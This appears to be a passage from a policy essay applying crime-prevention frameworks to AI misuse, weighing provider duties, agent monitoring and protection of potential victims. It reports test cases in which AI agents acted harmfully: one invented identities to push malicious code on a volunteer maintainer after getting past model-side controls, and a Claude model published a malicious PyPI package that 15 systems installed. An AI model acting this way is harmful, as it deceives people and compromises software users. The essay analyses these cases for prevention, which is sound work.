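Some of the principles carry over to software better than others. At a London concert venue, guards moved metal detectors around at random, and people carrying knives gave themselves away when they unexpectedly came upon a detector. An AI agent wouldn't be startled, but it might fall for a decoy, such as a fake password that raises an alarm when used. The eleven principles start from what an attacker is trying to achieve, so they help less with accidents. Ekblom and Hirschfield tested how security managers responded to their tool, but did not measure whether it prevented attacks.

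The Police Foundation proposes replacing "effort" with "difficulty". Measures would then aim to put a crime beyond the reach of many offenders, so that they never have to decide whether it is worth the trouble. The think tank includes restrictions on information and skills as well as on physical tools. This suits AI well, because models supply information and skills. But difficulty depends on the tools available, and a crime that is beyond a beginner this year may be easy with next year's models.

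The think tank also wants three modes of crime prevention that go beyond the immediate setting: strengthening legal deterrence, reducing people's tendency to offend through measures such as therapy, and building social ties through measures such as mentoring. There is good evidence that some of these programmes work with young people. But they won't influence a foreign spy, and they are a job for governments, since a provider is poorly placed to mentor a customer it knows only by an email address.

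Cornish and Clarke warned that trying to reduce offenders' motivation was a "black hole" for crime prevention. But developers can work directly on an AI agent's tendency to cause harm, because shaping a model's behavior is an ordinary part of building it. When Anthropic repeated its hacking exercises, newer models acted harmfully in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Claude Mythos 5. The lower rate is still too high to rely on training alone.

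Lemieux and Abouzeid would assign duties according to who controls the agent, the target and the setting. They give most of the responsibility to developers, who can monitor their agents and reward them for stopping when a task can't be done by permitted means. OpenAI now rewards its agents for this, which is a way to assist compliance (technique 24), and requires staff to pause any suspicious activity they can't clear within 30 minutes. The scheme is weaker when a criminal runs the agent, because the person instructing it is then the offender. The provider can still monitor and stop the agent, unless it runs on a downloaded model.

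### Strengthening potential victims

All five assumptions concern the offender or the offender's dealings with the provider. Potential victims can avoid many of these problems by protecting themselves. A repaired flaw stays closed however many attempts are made, whether by a spy, a beginner or an agent that nobody instructed. The repair also protects against models whose developers have no safeguards.

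In one of the AI Security Institute's tests, an agent invented several identities to persuade the volunteer maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The agent had already got past every control on the model's side, but the attack failed because the volunteer refused. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, a Claude model published a malicious package on the package index PyPI, and 15 systems installed it. The model had registered with a disposable email address, and PyPI could easily have stopped the attack by blocking the service that provided it.

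But victims can be careless or overstretched too. Hugging Face's security software detected the first signs of the attack but failed to mark them as urgent, so nobody alerted the on-call team. Small organisations often have no on-call team. The costs also fall on people who didn't create the danger and earn nothing from the model. Lemieux and Abouzeid stress that being able to prevent a crime doesn't by itself oblige a victim to do so.

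Potential victims of some kinds of misuse can do little to protect themselves. A woman can't prevent people from turning her online photographs into fake nude images, short of taking the photographs down. A population can't protect itself against a new virus overnight. Protecting potential victims is therefore most promising for attacks on software, where one repair can protect millions of users and providers could pay for much of the work.
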